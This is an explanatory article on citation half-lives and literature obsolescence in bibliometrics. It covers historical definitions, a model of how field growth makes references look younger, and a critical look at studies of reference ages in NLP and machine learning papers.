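# Citation half-lives and obsolescence rates of machine learning and AI safety literature

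## What a citation half-life is

A citation half-life measures how quickly research papers drop out of the reference lists of newer papers. It comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, where librarians wanted it to help decide how many years of a journal to keep on the shelves. The same kind of measurement bears on how long papers stay useful in machine learning (building computer systems that learn from data) and artificial intelligence (AI) safety (preventing harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems), though whether citations can show this is an open question.

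Citation half-lives matter to people who plan research over many years. A doctoral student picks a literature to master and still depends on it four or five years later. A funder who backs a ten-year programme hopes that results from the early years will still be useful at the end. If most papers in a field fall out of use within three years, both have reason to put less weight on particular results and more on skills and questions that might last longer.

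Bibliometricians use "obsolescence" to mean a decline over time in the use of a body of literature, usually measured by citations. A paper that is cited less often may still be valuable.

### The analogy with radioactive decay

Száva‐Kováts showed in *Unfounded attribution of the “half‐life” index‐number of literature obsolescence* (2002) that people had been applying the term "half-life" to literature for years before Burton and Kebler (1960), whom most accounts credit with it. Burton and Kebler, a librarian and a physicist, asked in *The “half‐life” of some scientific and technical literatures* whether radioactive decay was a fair model for the ageing of scientific literature. They hoped the analogy would help libraries plan their collections.

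One of them was the librarian Charles Gosnell, in 1944. Gosnell, in *Obsolescence of Books in College Libraries*, took three lists of recommended books and counted the titles from each publication year. Going back from the date of a list, the count climbed at first, peaked within three years and then fell away. Gosnell put the climb down to slow reviewing and selection, removed it, and fitted an exponential curve to the rest:

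$$y = y_0(1-\omega)^t$$

Here $y_0$ is the number of titles at the peak, $y$ is the number $t$ years further back, and $\omega$ is the yearly rate of obsolescence. Loans at Hamilton College fell by about 5% for each extra year of a book's age, which gives a half-life of about fourteen years. Because the decline is measured from the peak, this early half-life already left out the years in which use was still growing.

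A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each year it exists, so half of any sample decays in one half-life and half of the remainder in the next. Burton and Kebler first defined the half-life of literature on this model, as the time in which half of the literature now appearing becomes obsolete, but they immediately saw problems with the definition. Száva-Kováts quotes their reasons in a longer Hungarian version of the study, *A szakirodalom-avulás „felezési idő" mutatószámának a Burton-Kebler szerzőpároshoz való kötése* (2002). Researchers would have to agree on when a paper counts as obsolete, then wait thirty or forty years for the result. Old literature also becomes "unused, but not unusable", whereas an isotope disintegrates. Burton and Kebler therefore redefined the half-life as the period, counting back from the present, in which the newest half of the literature in active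 use was published. In practice, they counted literature as in active use if recent papers cited it.

The revised quantity is a median age. A librarian can compute it from existing reference lists, but it describes what authors cite in one period and does not follow individual papers as they age. Burton and Kebler closed their article by doubting the name "half-life", because an isotope's half-life is inherent to the substance while a literature's may change as its subject changes. A year later, Burton and Green recommended "median age" as the proper term in a footnote to *Technical Reports in Physics Literature*. Száva-Kováts found only eight later citations of that article, four of them by the same person, and none mentioned the proposed term.

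The analogy with radioactive decay fails in Burton and Green's own data, where citations rise before they fall. In two American physics journals from the first half of 1959, they found 335 citations to technical reports. Ten were to reports from 1959, 57 to reports from 1958 and 69 to reports from 1957. The number then fell to 48 each for 1956 and 1955, and to 28 for 1954. Citations rise at first because a scientist has to read a report, do new work and get it into print. Burton and Green described the curve as the product of a growth function with a half-life of 1.0 year and a decay function with a half-life of 2.1 years.

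Even after the peak, the decline need not run at a steady rate. If citations fall exponentially, the number at age $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\theta t}$, where $\theta$ is a constant, and the ratio of one year's citations to the previous year's is $e^{-\theta}$ at every age. Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz (2022), in *Modeling the obsolescence of research literature in disciplinary journals*, used a more flexible curve, the negative binomial distribution, for the ages of 872,442 references in 22,559 articles from 2019. In that model the ratio between neighbouring years has the form

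$$a(t) = q\left(1 + \frac{\alpha - 1}{t + 1}\right)$$

with constants $q$ (below 1) and $\alpha$ that differ from field to field. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the ratio starts high, so that citations can grow at first, and then sinks towards $q$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the early loss is steep and later eases. Either way, a half-life from one stretch of the curve is a poor guide to the rest of it.

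### Measuring the age of references

All the usual measures start from the citation age, which is the citing paper's publication year minus the cited paper's. Because only years count, an age of one can mean a gap of two days, from the end of December to the beginning of January, or almost two years. This imprecision matters a good deal in a field that mostly cites work from the last three years, though it hardly matters in history research.

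The citing half-life of a journal or field is the median age of the works it cites in a given year. The cited half-life is the median age of the citations its own papers receive in a given year, where a citation's age is the age of the cited paper at the time. Both figures appear in the Journal Citation Reports, Clarivate's annual set of journal statistics, whose *Glossary* defines them for subject categories as well as single journals. Clarivate's *A Closer Look at Cited and Citing Half-Lives* explains that "cited" refers to citations received and "citing" to citations given. The two half-lives can differ widely. For example, a journal of short reports on new software might cite almost nothing older than three years, while other people keep citing its best papers for twenty years.

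Some studies report the mean citation age, and others report the share of references in a given age range. The Price index, named after the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, is the percentage of references to material at most five years old. Price meant it to separate fast-growing fields with an intense research front from less active ones, as Larivière, Archambault and Gingras explain in *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (2007). Another such measure is the share of references to material more than ten years old.

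A paper with ten references, aged 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 29 years, has a median reference age of 2.5 years and a mean of 6.0 years. The mean is higher because the oldest reference contributes nearly half of the total age. Seven of the ten references are at most five years old, so the Price index is 70%. Two researchers could correctly report that the paper draws on work 2.5 years old or 6 years old, depending on whether they used the median or the mean.

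The half-life also depends on how years are counted. Clarivate's *Cited Half-Life* explains the decimals in the Journal Citation Reports with an example from the 2015 edition. The halfway point falls among the citations to papers from 2011, with 60 of them on the newer side and 40 on the older. The years 2012 to 2015 count as four full years and the 60% adds 0.6, so the half-life is 4.6. This convention counts the current year as year one. The five newest of the ten references are exactly those from the current year and the two before it, so the half-life of the ten is 3.0 instead of 2.5.

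A study must also decide how far back to look. Larivière and colleagues ran their calculations once with references up to 100 years old and once with references up to 20. They needed some limit because the database contained errors, such as cited works with a publication year of 15, and they stress that no limit is the true one. A 20-year limit removes one reference from the example, and every figure moves:

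| Measure | All ten references | References up to 20 years old |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Half-life by the Journal Citation Reports' counting | 3.0 years | 2.75 years |
| Mean age | 6.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Price index | 70% | 78% |
| Share older than ten years | 20% | 11% |

Real reference lists have the same lopsided shape. In the journals that Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz examined, the mean age of a reference was 21.7 years in history and the median was 13; in electrical and electronic engineering the figures were 7.9 and 5. The most common age was two or three years in all eight of their subfields, including history. The median ranged from 56% of the mean (general chemistry) to 73% (cell biology), whereas under pure exponential decay it would always be 69%. Means from one study therefore can't be safely compared with medians from another unless the underlying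 ages are available.

Until the data for 2017, Clarivate's Journal Citation Reports displayed every half-life above ten years as ">10". In *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, a study of 13,455 journals, Davis and Cochran (2015) entered each of these values as 11. They made up nearly 17.5% of the observations. Leaving them out barely changed the estimate of how fast half-lives were rising. The average half-life the study reported, 6.5 years, is probably too low, because even a journal with a half-life of 30 years was entered as 11.

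### Looking back and looking forward

A synchronous measure uses the ages of the works cited in a single year, while a diachronous measure tracks later citations to the papers published in a single year. The physicist J. D. Bernal made nearly the same distinction in *The Transmission of Scientific Information*, presented at a conference in Washington in 1958. He called the time from publication until half of all uses have happened the "true half-life", and thought it extremely hard to measure. People could measure the "back half-life", which is how far back from a given date one must go to cover half of the references. Bernal put the back half-life at about two years for physics and fifteen for biology.

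The cited half-life of a journal is a synchronous measure, as Glänzel points out in *Towards a model for diachronous and synchronous citation analyses* (2003), because the citing year is fixed and the publication years vary. It is easy to confuse with Bernal's true half-life because it concerns the citations that the journal's papers receive, and Clarivate's guide adds to the confusion by likening it to a "shelf life". In 2026, a journal that began in 2021 can receive citations only to papers that are at most five years old, so its cited half-life will look short even if its papers go on being cited for decades. Diodato, in a dictionary entry, defines half-life as a diachronous measure, the median publication year of the citing documents minus the publication year of the cited ones. A reader who sees only the word "half-life" therefore has to check whether the author means a synchronous or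 a diachronous measure.

Glänzel gives the forward-looking version an exact form. Let $X(t)$ be the number of citations that a paper has collected $t$ years after publication. The half-life is the smallest $t$ for which

$$E[X(t)] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,E[X(\infty)]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all papers of that year. The trouble lies in $X(\infty)$, the lifetime total, which nobody knows while citations are still coming in. This is right-censoring: a recent paper's later citations have not happened yet. A study that stops after ten years puts the ten-year total in place of the lifetime total, and so gets a half-life that is too short.

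Studies disagree on how much the direction matters. Glänzel took three journals from 1980 and compared the ages of their references with the time their papers took to be cited, both over 21 years. The median was 2.3 years looking back and 5.3 looking forward for the biology journal *Cell*, 4.7 and 6.7 for the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, and 5.6 and 7.5 for a German journal of probability theory. But in a 1987 comparison by Stinson and Lancaster, which Shahzad, Alhoori and colleagues summarise in *Quantifying the Online Long-Term Interest in Research* (2022), the two methods gave similar results except in the first two years. That comparison covered 19 years and used 13,734 citations for the diachronous count and 3,669 for the synchronous one.

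Glänzel's gap is too large to ignore, but it does not isolate the effect of direction. The backward figure for *Cell* describes the works that *Cell* cited, while the forward figure describes *Cell*'s own papers, which may have lasted better than the average work in their reference lists. Growth in the literature is also a reason to expect the two directions to differ. Line (1974), in *Does Physics Literature Obsolesce?*, argued that a synchronous count cannot show how the use of a given paper changes over time unless it corrects for the size of the literature at different dates, because a growing field always has more new papers to cite than old ones. Line thought this correction was hard to make precisely, and preferred to take past articles and count their citations year by year.

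## How the growth of a field makes its references look younger

Line distrusted synchronous counts because growth alone fills reference lists with recent papers. A simple model illustrates how large this effect can be, although no real field grows at a perfectly steady rate and real papers take a year or two to reach their citation peak.

### Growth and ageing in a single reference list

Suppose that a field's output of papers grows at an exponential rate $g$ per year. For every paper that comes out now, $e^{-ga}$ papers came out $a$ years ago. Suppose also that papers lose relevance at a rate $\lambda$, so that an author's chance of citing a paper of age $a$ is $e^{-\lambda a}$ times the chance of citing a brand-new one. The number of references of age $a$ is then proportional to

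$$e^{-ga}\times e^{-\lambda a} = e^{-(g+\lambda)a}$$

and the median age of the references is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{g+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda = 0.10$, a paper loses roughly a tenth of its relevance each year. The median reference is then 5.3 years old in a field with $g = 0.03$, and 1.7 years old in a field with $g = 0.30$, where output rises by about 35% a year. Papers lose relevance equally fast in both fields, but someone comparing the median ages might conclude that knowledge goes out of date three times as fast in the second.

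Ghaffari and Wilson (2023) set $\lambda$ to zero in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles*. In their basic model, a new paper is equally likely to cite any earlier paper, whatever its age. References are still young, because the share of references that are at least ten years old equals the share of all papers that are that old. At $g = 0.30$, the median reference age would be 2.3 years even with no obsolescence.

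Ghaffari and Wilson suggest that some of the confusion in the literature on obsolescence may come from mixing up two probabilities. One is $P(\text{old}\mid\text{cited})$, the chance that a cited paper is old, which can be calculated from a set of reference lists. Obsolescence is about the other, $P(\text{cited}\mid\text{old})$, the chance that an old paper is cited. In a young, fast-growing field, few references are old partly because few papers are old.

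Their own evidence that papers don't age is weak. They sampled thirty articles from 2016 in each of four fields (chemistry, mathematics, economics and oncology) and found a median reference age of five years in all four, as their model predicted. But they counted only references published since 2006, and ageing is hard to detect in a ten-year window.

Larger studies that correct for growth do find ageing. *The Time Dimension of Science* (Yin and Wang, 2017) used the Web of Science citation index and divided the citations to papers from each past year by the number of papers published that year. The corrected counts still rose to a peak and then fell. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (Higham, Governale and colleagues, 2017) adjusted citations to American Physical Society journals for inflation in the number of citations and for the tendency of well-cited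 papers to attract more citations. After these adjustments, citations declined steadily with time since publication.

Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, notes that scientists published relatively little during the two world wars, and that the average age of references rose because authors were mostly citing prewar work. Larivière and colleagues likewise attribute much of the rise in reference ages since the 1970s to slower growth in the number of papers. *Back to the past* (2016) questions this explanation because science did not seem to be entering a period of slow growth, and looks for other causes.

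Comparisons within single fields have not settled how strongly growth and obsolescence are linked. According to Shahzad and colleagues, Gupta found in 1998 that fast growth in theoretical population genetics was not necessarily accompanied by fast obsolescence. A year later, Sangam found that faster growth in psychology was associated with both more obsolescence and a longer half-life, which is hard to reconcile with the model.

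If $g$ is known, one can try to correct for it. Line (1970), in *The ‘Half‐Life’ of Periodical Literature*, proposed a correction that, in the model, amounts to subtracting $g$ from the observed rate of decline. In Traag's example, where the median reference age is seven years and growth is 5% a year, the corrected half-life is almost fourteen years, although a librarian using the uncorrected figure might consider removing items after seven. *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence* recommends counting uses per available item for much the same reason.

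The correction can also fail. Egghe and Rousseau (2000), in *Aging, obsolescence, impact, growth and utilization*, apply it to a literature that grows by 10% a year while the number of references falls by only 2% per year of age, and get a half-life of −9.2 years. The result is negative because the average old paper in such a literature gets more citations than the average new one, so there is no half-life.

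### Following the same papers forward

A diachronous count gives a different answer. Let every new paper contain $m$ references, the same number each year. If the field publishes $N$ papers this year, they make $mN$ references, of which a share $(g+\lambda)e^{-(g+\lambda)a}$ goes to papers of age $a$. There are $Ne^{-ga}$ papers of that age to divide them among, so each receives on average

$$\frac{mN(g+\lambda)e^{-(g+\lambda)a}}{Ne^{-ga}} = m(g+\lambda)e^{-\lambda a}$$

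citations per year. Growth raises the starting level, but yearly citations to a given paper fall at the rate $\lambda$ whatever $g$ is. With $\lambda = 0.10$ they halve every 6.9 years. For papers with 30 references each, the two fields compare as follows:

| In the model, with λ = 0.10 | Slow growth (g = 0.03) | Fast growth (g = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of references | 5.3 years | 1.7 years |
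| References at most five years old | 48% | 86% |
| References more than ten years old | 27% | 2% |
| Citations per year to a brand-new paper | 3.9 | 12 |
| Time for a paper's yearly citations to halve | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |

Growth drops out because its two effects, which Egghe and Rousseau describe, cancel exactly when $m$ is constant and growth is steady. More new papers mean more reference lists in which an old paper could appear, but also more competition for places in those lists.

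Older work on growth reached a different conclusion about forward counts. Brookes (1970), in *The Growth, Utility, and Obsolescence of Scientific Periodical Literature*, objected that Line's correction was questionable and impractical, and that the analysis also had to allow for growth in the number of contributors. Egghe (1993), in *On the influence of growth on obsolescence*, proved under exponential models that faster growth increases obsolescence in synchronous studies and decreases it in diachronous (forward) ones. Egghe, Rao and Rousseau (1995), in *On the influence of production on utilization functions*, gave a shorter proof of both results.

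Part of the disagreement is about which papers to follow. The model above follows papers from a single year, whereas Egghe's functions combine the citations to papers from every year of a growing period, so new papers keep joining the set. Total citations to such a set can stay steady even while each paper in it is cited less. Egghe and Rousseau later judged these functions more appropriate as measures of utilisation than of ageing.

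But growth can also slow the decline in citations to a single year's papers, if reference lists get longer. If $m$ grows at a rate $h$, yearly citations to a given paper fall at the rate $\lambda - h$. Ghaffari and Wilson's more general model is a special case, in which each new paper cites each earlier one with a probability that depends only on the earlier paper's age. Reference lists then grow with the stock of earlier papers, so $h = g$ and citations fall at the rate $\lambda - g$, rather than at $\lambda$ as they do when $m$ is constant.

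In a fast-growing field, assuming a fixed citation probability for each pair of papers soon gives absurd results. At $g = 0.30$, a typical reference list would grow from 30 entries to about 600 in ten years, and with $\lambda = 0.10$, citations to old papers would rise forever. Ghaffari and Wilson show that if the literature grows exponentially, reference lists must too, whatever the citation probabilities, and they acknowledge that data for 1900 to 2004 clearly contradict this. The fixed-probability assumption fits better for 2006 to 2016, when growth in their four fields was closer to linear.

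Yin and Wang found that reference lists have been getting longer, so constant $m$ isn't quite right either. They also found that papers from 1970 received 7.87% more citations in 2013 than in 2006. Exponential growth in the number of papers cancels out of the forward count in their formula, as it does in the model, but growth in references per paper does not. A forward half-life that ignores the lengthening of reference lists can therefore make papers look longer-lived than they are.

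A more serious problem is that $\lambda$ may itself depend on $g$. New papers can replace old ones by giving better results on the same question, and this may happen sooner in a field that publishes more papers. Traag describes a study by Parolo and colleagues in which citations, counted forward from each paper's peak, fell off faster for recent papers than for earlier ones. The difference disappeared when they measured time by the number of papers published instead of in years. If the same is true elsewhere, growth makes reference lists younger by adding recent papers to cite, which distorts the measurement, but it also makes individual papers fade sooner, which is a real effect.

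### The dispute over AI's young references

Researchers disagree about why AI papers cite such recent work. Some had criticized the field of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for forgetting older work. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) studied about 300,000 papers from 2013 to 2022 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. They found that references had become younger in all four AI categories they examined, but older in mathematics and particle physics.

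They attribute the fall in reference age to the pace of the AI fields. When they plotted yearly change in reference age against yearly growth in submissions, the AI categories had both the fastest growth and the largest falls in age. They also note that submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so 2022 could count as five years at the 2013 rate.

The association fits the model but does not show which part of it is responsible. Nguyen and Eger mention both the influx of papers, which is $g$, and quickly changing methods, which would raise $\lambda$. The "five years" comparison is also misleading because it concerns the level of output rather than its growth rate. If a field grew fivefold and then stopped growing, its references would eventually be as old as those of any other static field with the same $\lambda$.

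Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, dispute the growth explanation. They sampled papers in 20 broad fields, together with NLP and machine learning, from a database of about 240 million papers, and covered 1980 to 2023. To control for the number of papers, they divided the mean citation age by a logarithm:

$$\text{volume-adjusted age} = \frac{\text{mean citation age}}{\log(V+1)}$$

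where $V$ is the field's number of papers in the year. The adjusted age still fell in recent years, by 10.4% for NLP, and they concluded that growth in publications was not directly driving the trend.

The formula can't support that conclusion, because it corrects for a field's size, while the mean reference age in the model depends on the field's growth rate. In the fast-growing field, the mean reference age stays at $1/(g+\lambda)$, or 2.5 years. If the field's output grows from 10,000 papers a year to 110,000, which takes eight years at this rate, the volume-adjusted age falls by 21%. The adjusted figure falls by construction whenever volume rises and the mean age stays the same. A correction for growth should instead raise the age of references in fast-growing fields to make up for the shortage of old papers.

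Other methods avoid this by using the number of papers published in each cited year. Yin and Wang divide by this number. *Keeping Score* (Oppenlaender and Hosio, 2025), a study of the main conference on human–computer interaction, weights citations by each past year's share of all papers.

The reported figures for NLP are also puzzling. Wahle and colleagues compare the 10.4% fall in adjusted age with a 12.8% fall in mean age. If volume had risen, the adjusted age should have fallen by more than the mean age. Both numbers can be right over the same period only if $\log(V+1)$ shrank by 2.7%. In a field of 50,000 papers a year, that would mean losing about a quarter of its output.

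A likelier explanation is that the two percentages measure different things. Wahle and colleagues call the 12.8% a fall in citation age in their abstract, and again when they compare it with the adjusted figure. In their detailed results on older work, however, it is the fall since 2015 in the share of NLP citations that go to papers more than ten years old. If the mean age fell by, say, 5%, and $\log(V+1)$ rose by 6%, the adjusted age would fall by 10.4%, and over half of that fall would come from the adjustment. For a field that started with 50,000 papers a year, a 6% rise in $\log(V+1)$ would mean that output nearly doubled.

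Wahle and colleagues also report low correlations between volume and mean citation age over the whole period, 0.19 for NLP and 0.28 for computer science. These are consistent with the growth explanation, since under steady growth volume rises every year while the age of references stays constant. The overall figures also conceal large changes over time. For NLP, the correlation was 0.65 from 2000 to 2010 and −0.47 from 2010 to 2020, and machine learning and computer science show the same reversal. Nguyen and Eger would expect the negative correlations after 2010, but these are weak evidence because any two quantities that move steadily over ten years will be correlated.

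Wahle and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that many fields are growing but their citation habits have changed in different ways. Across their 20 fields, the share of citations to older work had fallen by 2.2% from its peak in 2019. Growth could explain that decline only if it also sped up in these fields, which they do not test.

### Testing the growth explanation on machine learning

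Nguyen and Eger's data allow a more direct test. The table shows the number of papers submitted each year to cs.LG, arXiv's machine learning category, and the age of their references.

| Year | Submissions | Growth on previous year | Mean reference age | Median reference age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,736 | 102% | 7.96 years | 4.5 years |
| 2019 | 8,841 | 87% | 7.83 years | 4 years |
| 2020 | 11,097 | 26% | 7.68 years | 4 years |
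| 2021 | 13,087 | 18% | 7.46 years | 4 years |
| 2022 | 13,754 | 5% | 7.61 years | 4 years |

Growth nearly stopped, but reference ages barely changed. With $\lambda = 0.10$ and each year's growth rate, the formula gives a median age of 1.0 year in 2019 and 4.6 years in 2022. This appears to count against the growth explanation.

However, the formula holds only when growth has been steady for a long time. Most of the cs.LG papers available to an author in 2022 dated from the boom of the previous few years, so the age of references should respond to a slowdown with a lag. Replacing smooth growth with the actual yearly submissions since 2013, again with $\lambda = 0.10$, gives a median age of one year in both 2019 and 2022. If papers begin to attract citations only two years after they appear, the median is three years in both. So the model can reproduce the flat line, though neither version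 gives the reported median of four years. If submissions had stayed at their 2022 level, the median should eventually have climbed towards 6.9 years plus any delay before the first citations.

The delay makes $\lambda$ very hard to recover from reference ages. Submissions to cs.LG grew at an average exponential rate of 0.33 between 2013 and 2022. With no delay, a median age of four years implies $\lambda = -0.16$, the same kind of impossible result that Egghe and Rousseau got from Line's formula. A two-year delay gives $\lambda = 0.02$, or almost no ageing, while a three-year delay gives 0.36, which would halve a paper's yearly citations in under two years.

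The growth rate is also uncertain. Machine learning papers cite plenty of work from outside cs.LG, and some of the rise in submissions may come from researchers who used to publish elsewhere and now post on arXiv. Nguyen and Eger raise this second problem for economics. Growth as fast as machine learning's could easily explain very young references, but these data are compatible with papers aging hardly at all or very fast.

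## How old the references in machine learning papers are

According to Nguyen and Eger, half of the references in machine learning papers from 2022 were to works at most four years old, compared with twelve years for papers on partial differential equations. Reference ages alone cannot separate the growth of a literature from the ageing of its papers, but they show which years of the literature researchers draw on. The studies that track reference ages are all synchronous, meaning that they look back from the citing papers to the works those papers cite.

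### The turn in language research after 2014

NLP has the longest record, because the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps a free online archive, the ACL Anthology, of papers going back to the 1960s. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) looked up the references of about 71,500 Anthology papers in Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers. About 62% of the cited works came from the five years before the citing paper, and about 17% were more than ten years old. Averaged across papers, the mean reference age was 6.0 years. The most common age was one year, after which the number of citations halved about every four years.

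From 1990 to 2014 the references got older, except for a dip between 1998 and 2004. Then the direction changed. The median paper of 2021 had a mean reference age almost 2.5 years lower than the median paper of 2014. Works at least ten years old made up about 30% of references in 2014 and 17.5% in 2021, the lowest share in the series. (The overall figure of 17% is lower still, probably in part because it leaves out works that are exactly ten years old.)

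Singh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the growing number of papers and to the adoption of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). The timing fits, but they did not test this explanation, and they caution that their results are only associations.

They also describe recent papers as having the least diverse reference ages on record. This claim is harder to accept because their diversity index is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of the papers' mean reference ages. The index is therefore highest when every paper has the same mean reference age, which is the opposite of what they say it measures. The median doesn't have this problem, and it changes direction in the same year.

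Bollmann and Elliott (2020), in *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, had already found the same shift from rising to falling reference ages in a smaller set of 8,722 papers, published between 2010 and 2019 in four ACL conferences and two journals. They used a program to extract the reference lists from PDF files rather than relying on a citation database, and they excluded ages above 50 years because most were extraction errors. The mean age of a reference rose from 7.3 years in 2010 to 7.7 in 2013, then fell every year to 5.5 in 2019. The median rose from 5 to 6, then fell to 3. Because the two studies collected references differently, their agreement on timing is unlikely to come from a fault in one database.

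The average changed substantially, but the difference between individual references was modest. A reference drawn at random from the 2012 papers is older than one drawn at random from the 2019 papers 59% of the time.

### Longer reference lists

The average age of references can fall because papers cite more new works, even if they cite as many old ones as before. Singh and colleagues found that the reference lists of ACL papers grew by 42% between 2014 and 2021. Bollmann and Elliott found that the growth up to 2019 came mostly from works no more than three years old. The number of references per paper to works at least 15 years old stayed about the same throughout the decade.

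Longer reference lists could account for much of the fall. Suppose a paper has 20 references with a mean age of 7.7 years, the average for 2013. Adding eight references with a mean age of 1.5 years, without removing any, lowers the mean to 5.9 years. The actual mean in 2019 was 5.5 years.

Longer reference lists also shrink the share of older work. In a list of 20 references from 2014, the 30% that are at least ten years old amount to six works. In a list of 28 from 2021, 17.5% amounts to about five. The share fell by over 40%, but the number of older works fell by only about a sixth.

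The ACL's main conference limited the space for references in 2011 and from 2013 to 2015, then lifted the limit in 2016, which may have helped reference lists grow. Bollmann and Elliott doubt that this affected their results, because lists got longer even while the limit applied.

The old works that researchers cite have changed. In every year after 2010, more than half of the citations to works at least 15 years old went to works that no paper in the 2010 set had cited. The most cited old paper in 2019, with 250 citations, was the 2002 paper that introduced BLEU, a measure of translation quality. A 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a type of neural network, was third with 91, and it first appears in the reference lists in 2014. A 1992 paper on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, first appears in 2016 and had 83 citations in 2019. As NLP researchers took up neural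 networks, they began citing old papers they had not been using, as well as new ones.

Some of this turnover may be due to chance, since the 2010 papers contain fewer than a quarter as many references as the 2019 papers, and a work could easily be missing from the smaller set. Their finding that citations to old work have gone to a less varied set of papers since 2013 needs similar caution. The number of different old works divided by the number of citations to old works did fall, but this ratio would tend to fall anyway as the set of citing papers grows, because more papers means more repeated references.

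### Machine learning compared with other sciences

The best yearly figures for machine learning come from Nguyen and Eger's study of 15 arXiv categories. They averaged the reference ages within each paper, then across papers, so a paper with ten references counts as much as one with a hundred. The table covers the 11 categories with usable figures for both 2013 and 2022.

| arXiv category | Mean age, 2013 | Mean age, 2022 | Median age, 2013 | Median age, 2022 |
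|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7 | 4 |
| NLP (cs.CL) | 10.9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Computer vision (cs.CV) | 9.5 | 5.9 | 7 | 4 |
| Computer networking | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Information theory | 9.7 | 10.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 8 |
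| Population biology | 14.0 | 14.6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 | 10 | 12 |

In 2013, particle physicists cited slightly newer work than machine learning researchers did, by both the mean and the median. Over the next nine years, references got older in particle physics and newer in machine learning, and by 2022 the mean reference in particle physics was six years older than in machine learning.

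Networking papers also cite recent work. Their references were the youngest in the table in 2013, and in 2022 the mean age was still lower than in machine learning. Yet networking submissions grew by only 69% over the period, while machine learning submissions grew almost twentyfold, so a field can have very young references without a huge increase in new papers.

The mean age of references in the AI categories fell mostly before 2020. In computer vision it fell from 6.0 years in 2019 to 5.9 in 2022, and in NLP from 6.3 in 2020 to 6.2 in 2022. Nguyen and Eger take this as a sign that the decline may soon stop.

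### Weak spots in the arXiv figures

The starting values for 2013 are less reliable than the end values. In NLP, the 2013 mean of 10.9 years comes from only 219 papers and is over three years higher than Bollmann and Elliott's mean for ACL papers of the same year. By 2019 the difference had shrunk to about one year (6.6 against 5.5), and the median was three years in both studies. Few NLP researchers posted on arXiv in 2013, and those who did may not have been typical. If so, part of the 44% fall in reference age in arXiv's NLP category comes from a change in who was posting.

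The largest fall is in cs.AI, the category for AI in general, where the mean went from 17.6 years in 2013 to 7.2 in 2022. The table omits this category because the 2013 mean looks wrong. Submissions to cs.AI fell from 1,383 in 2013 to 663 in 2014, while every other AI category grew. The 2013 median, 18 years, is also higher than the mean, which happens in no other category with more than a handful of papers. A bulk upload of old papers in 2013 would explain both oddities, because the references in a 1995 paper dated 2013 would seem 18 years older than they were when it was written.

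arXiv does hold such papers. It lists old papers from the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence under 2013 submission dates, although they first appeared years earlier. We don't know how many are in the dataset, but a plausible number would be enough to explain the 2013 average. If half of the 2013 papers had the 2014 average reference age of 12.2 years, the other half would need an average of 23 years. A paper from 1995 would have that average if its references were five years old when it came out.

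Measured from 2014 instead, the fall in cs.AI is 41% rather than 59%. The choice of starting year also affects Nguyen and Eger's main result, that reference ages in AI roughly halved. The average of their four AI categories fell by 45%, from 12.2 years to 6.7, but without cs.AI it fell by 37%.

The two researchers obtained references for 99% of the papers in the four computer science categories outside AI, but for only 51% of those in machine learning. They explain that some requests to Semantic Scholar timed out, but random timeouts should affect all fields about equally, so the missing machine learning papers may differ from the rest in some way. The researchers also found in a manual check that Semantic Scholar makes more errors with older publications.

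Their figures for old references are the least trustworthy. They report that only 3.4% of references in NLP papers from 2022 were at least ten years old, yet the mean age that year was 6.2 years and the median was 3. If the references under ten years old averaged three years, the remaining 3.4% would have to average almost a century. For partial differential equations in 2013, they report that only 17% of references were at least ten years old, but their median of 10 years means that about half were. Singh and colleagues report a share of 17.5% for NLP in 2021, nearly five times the arXiv figure for the same year. The means and medians are more plausible and safer to rely on.

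The share of old references in algorithms papers also drops from 16% in 2021 to 3.67% in 2022. The 2022 figure looks like a misprint because it is identical to the NLP figure for 2021. The mean ages for general economics and statistical finance match each other to two decimal places in 2020, 2021 and 2022, so at least one column must be wrong. The table above omits both, as well as signal processing, which had two papers in 2013.

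### Smaller gaps in OpenAlex

Wahle and colleagues found much smaller differences between fields. They sampled 1% of each field's papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, or 30,000 papers if the field was small. The mean reference age was 9.4 years in NLP, 9.5 in medicine, 9.6 in machine learning, 10.8 in physics, 11.5 in mathematics and 14.9 in history. The gap between machine learning and mathematics was 1.9 years, whereas the gap between machine learning and partial differential equations in the arXiv data was 9.6 years in 2022.

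These figures are averages over 1980 to 2023, so they would understate the difference if machine learning diverged from the other sciences mainly after 2013. This cannot be the main explanation, though, because Singh and colleagues also pooled papers from several decades and got a mean of 6.0 years for NLP.

How broadly each source defines the fields probably matters more. OpenAlex labels 965,000 papers as NLP, over thirteen times as many as the ACL Anthology contains. It labels 3.7 million as machine learning, while the arXiv category received about 58,000 in ten years. A paper can carry several labels, so a study that applies machine learning to crop yields or X-rays might count as machine learning and also cite the older literature of agriculture or medicine. The arXiv figures are a better guide to what researchers at the main machine learning conferences read, and the OpenAlex figures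 are a better guide to what everyone who uses machine learning in published work reads.

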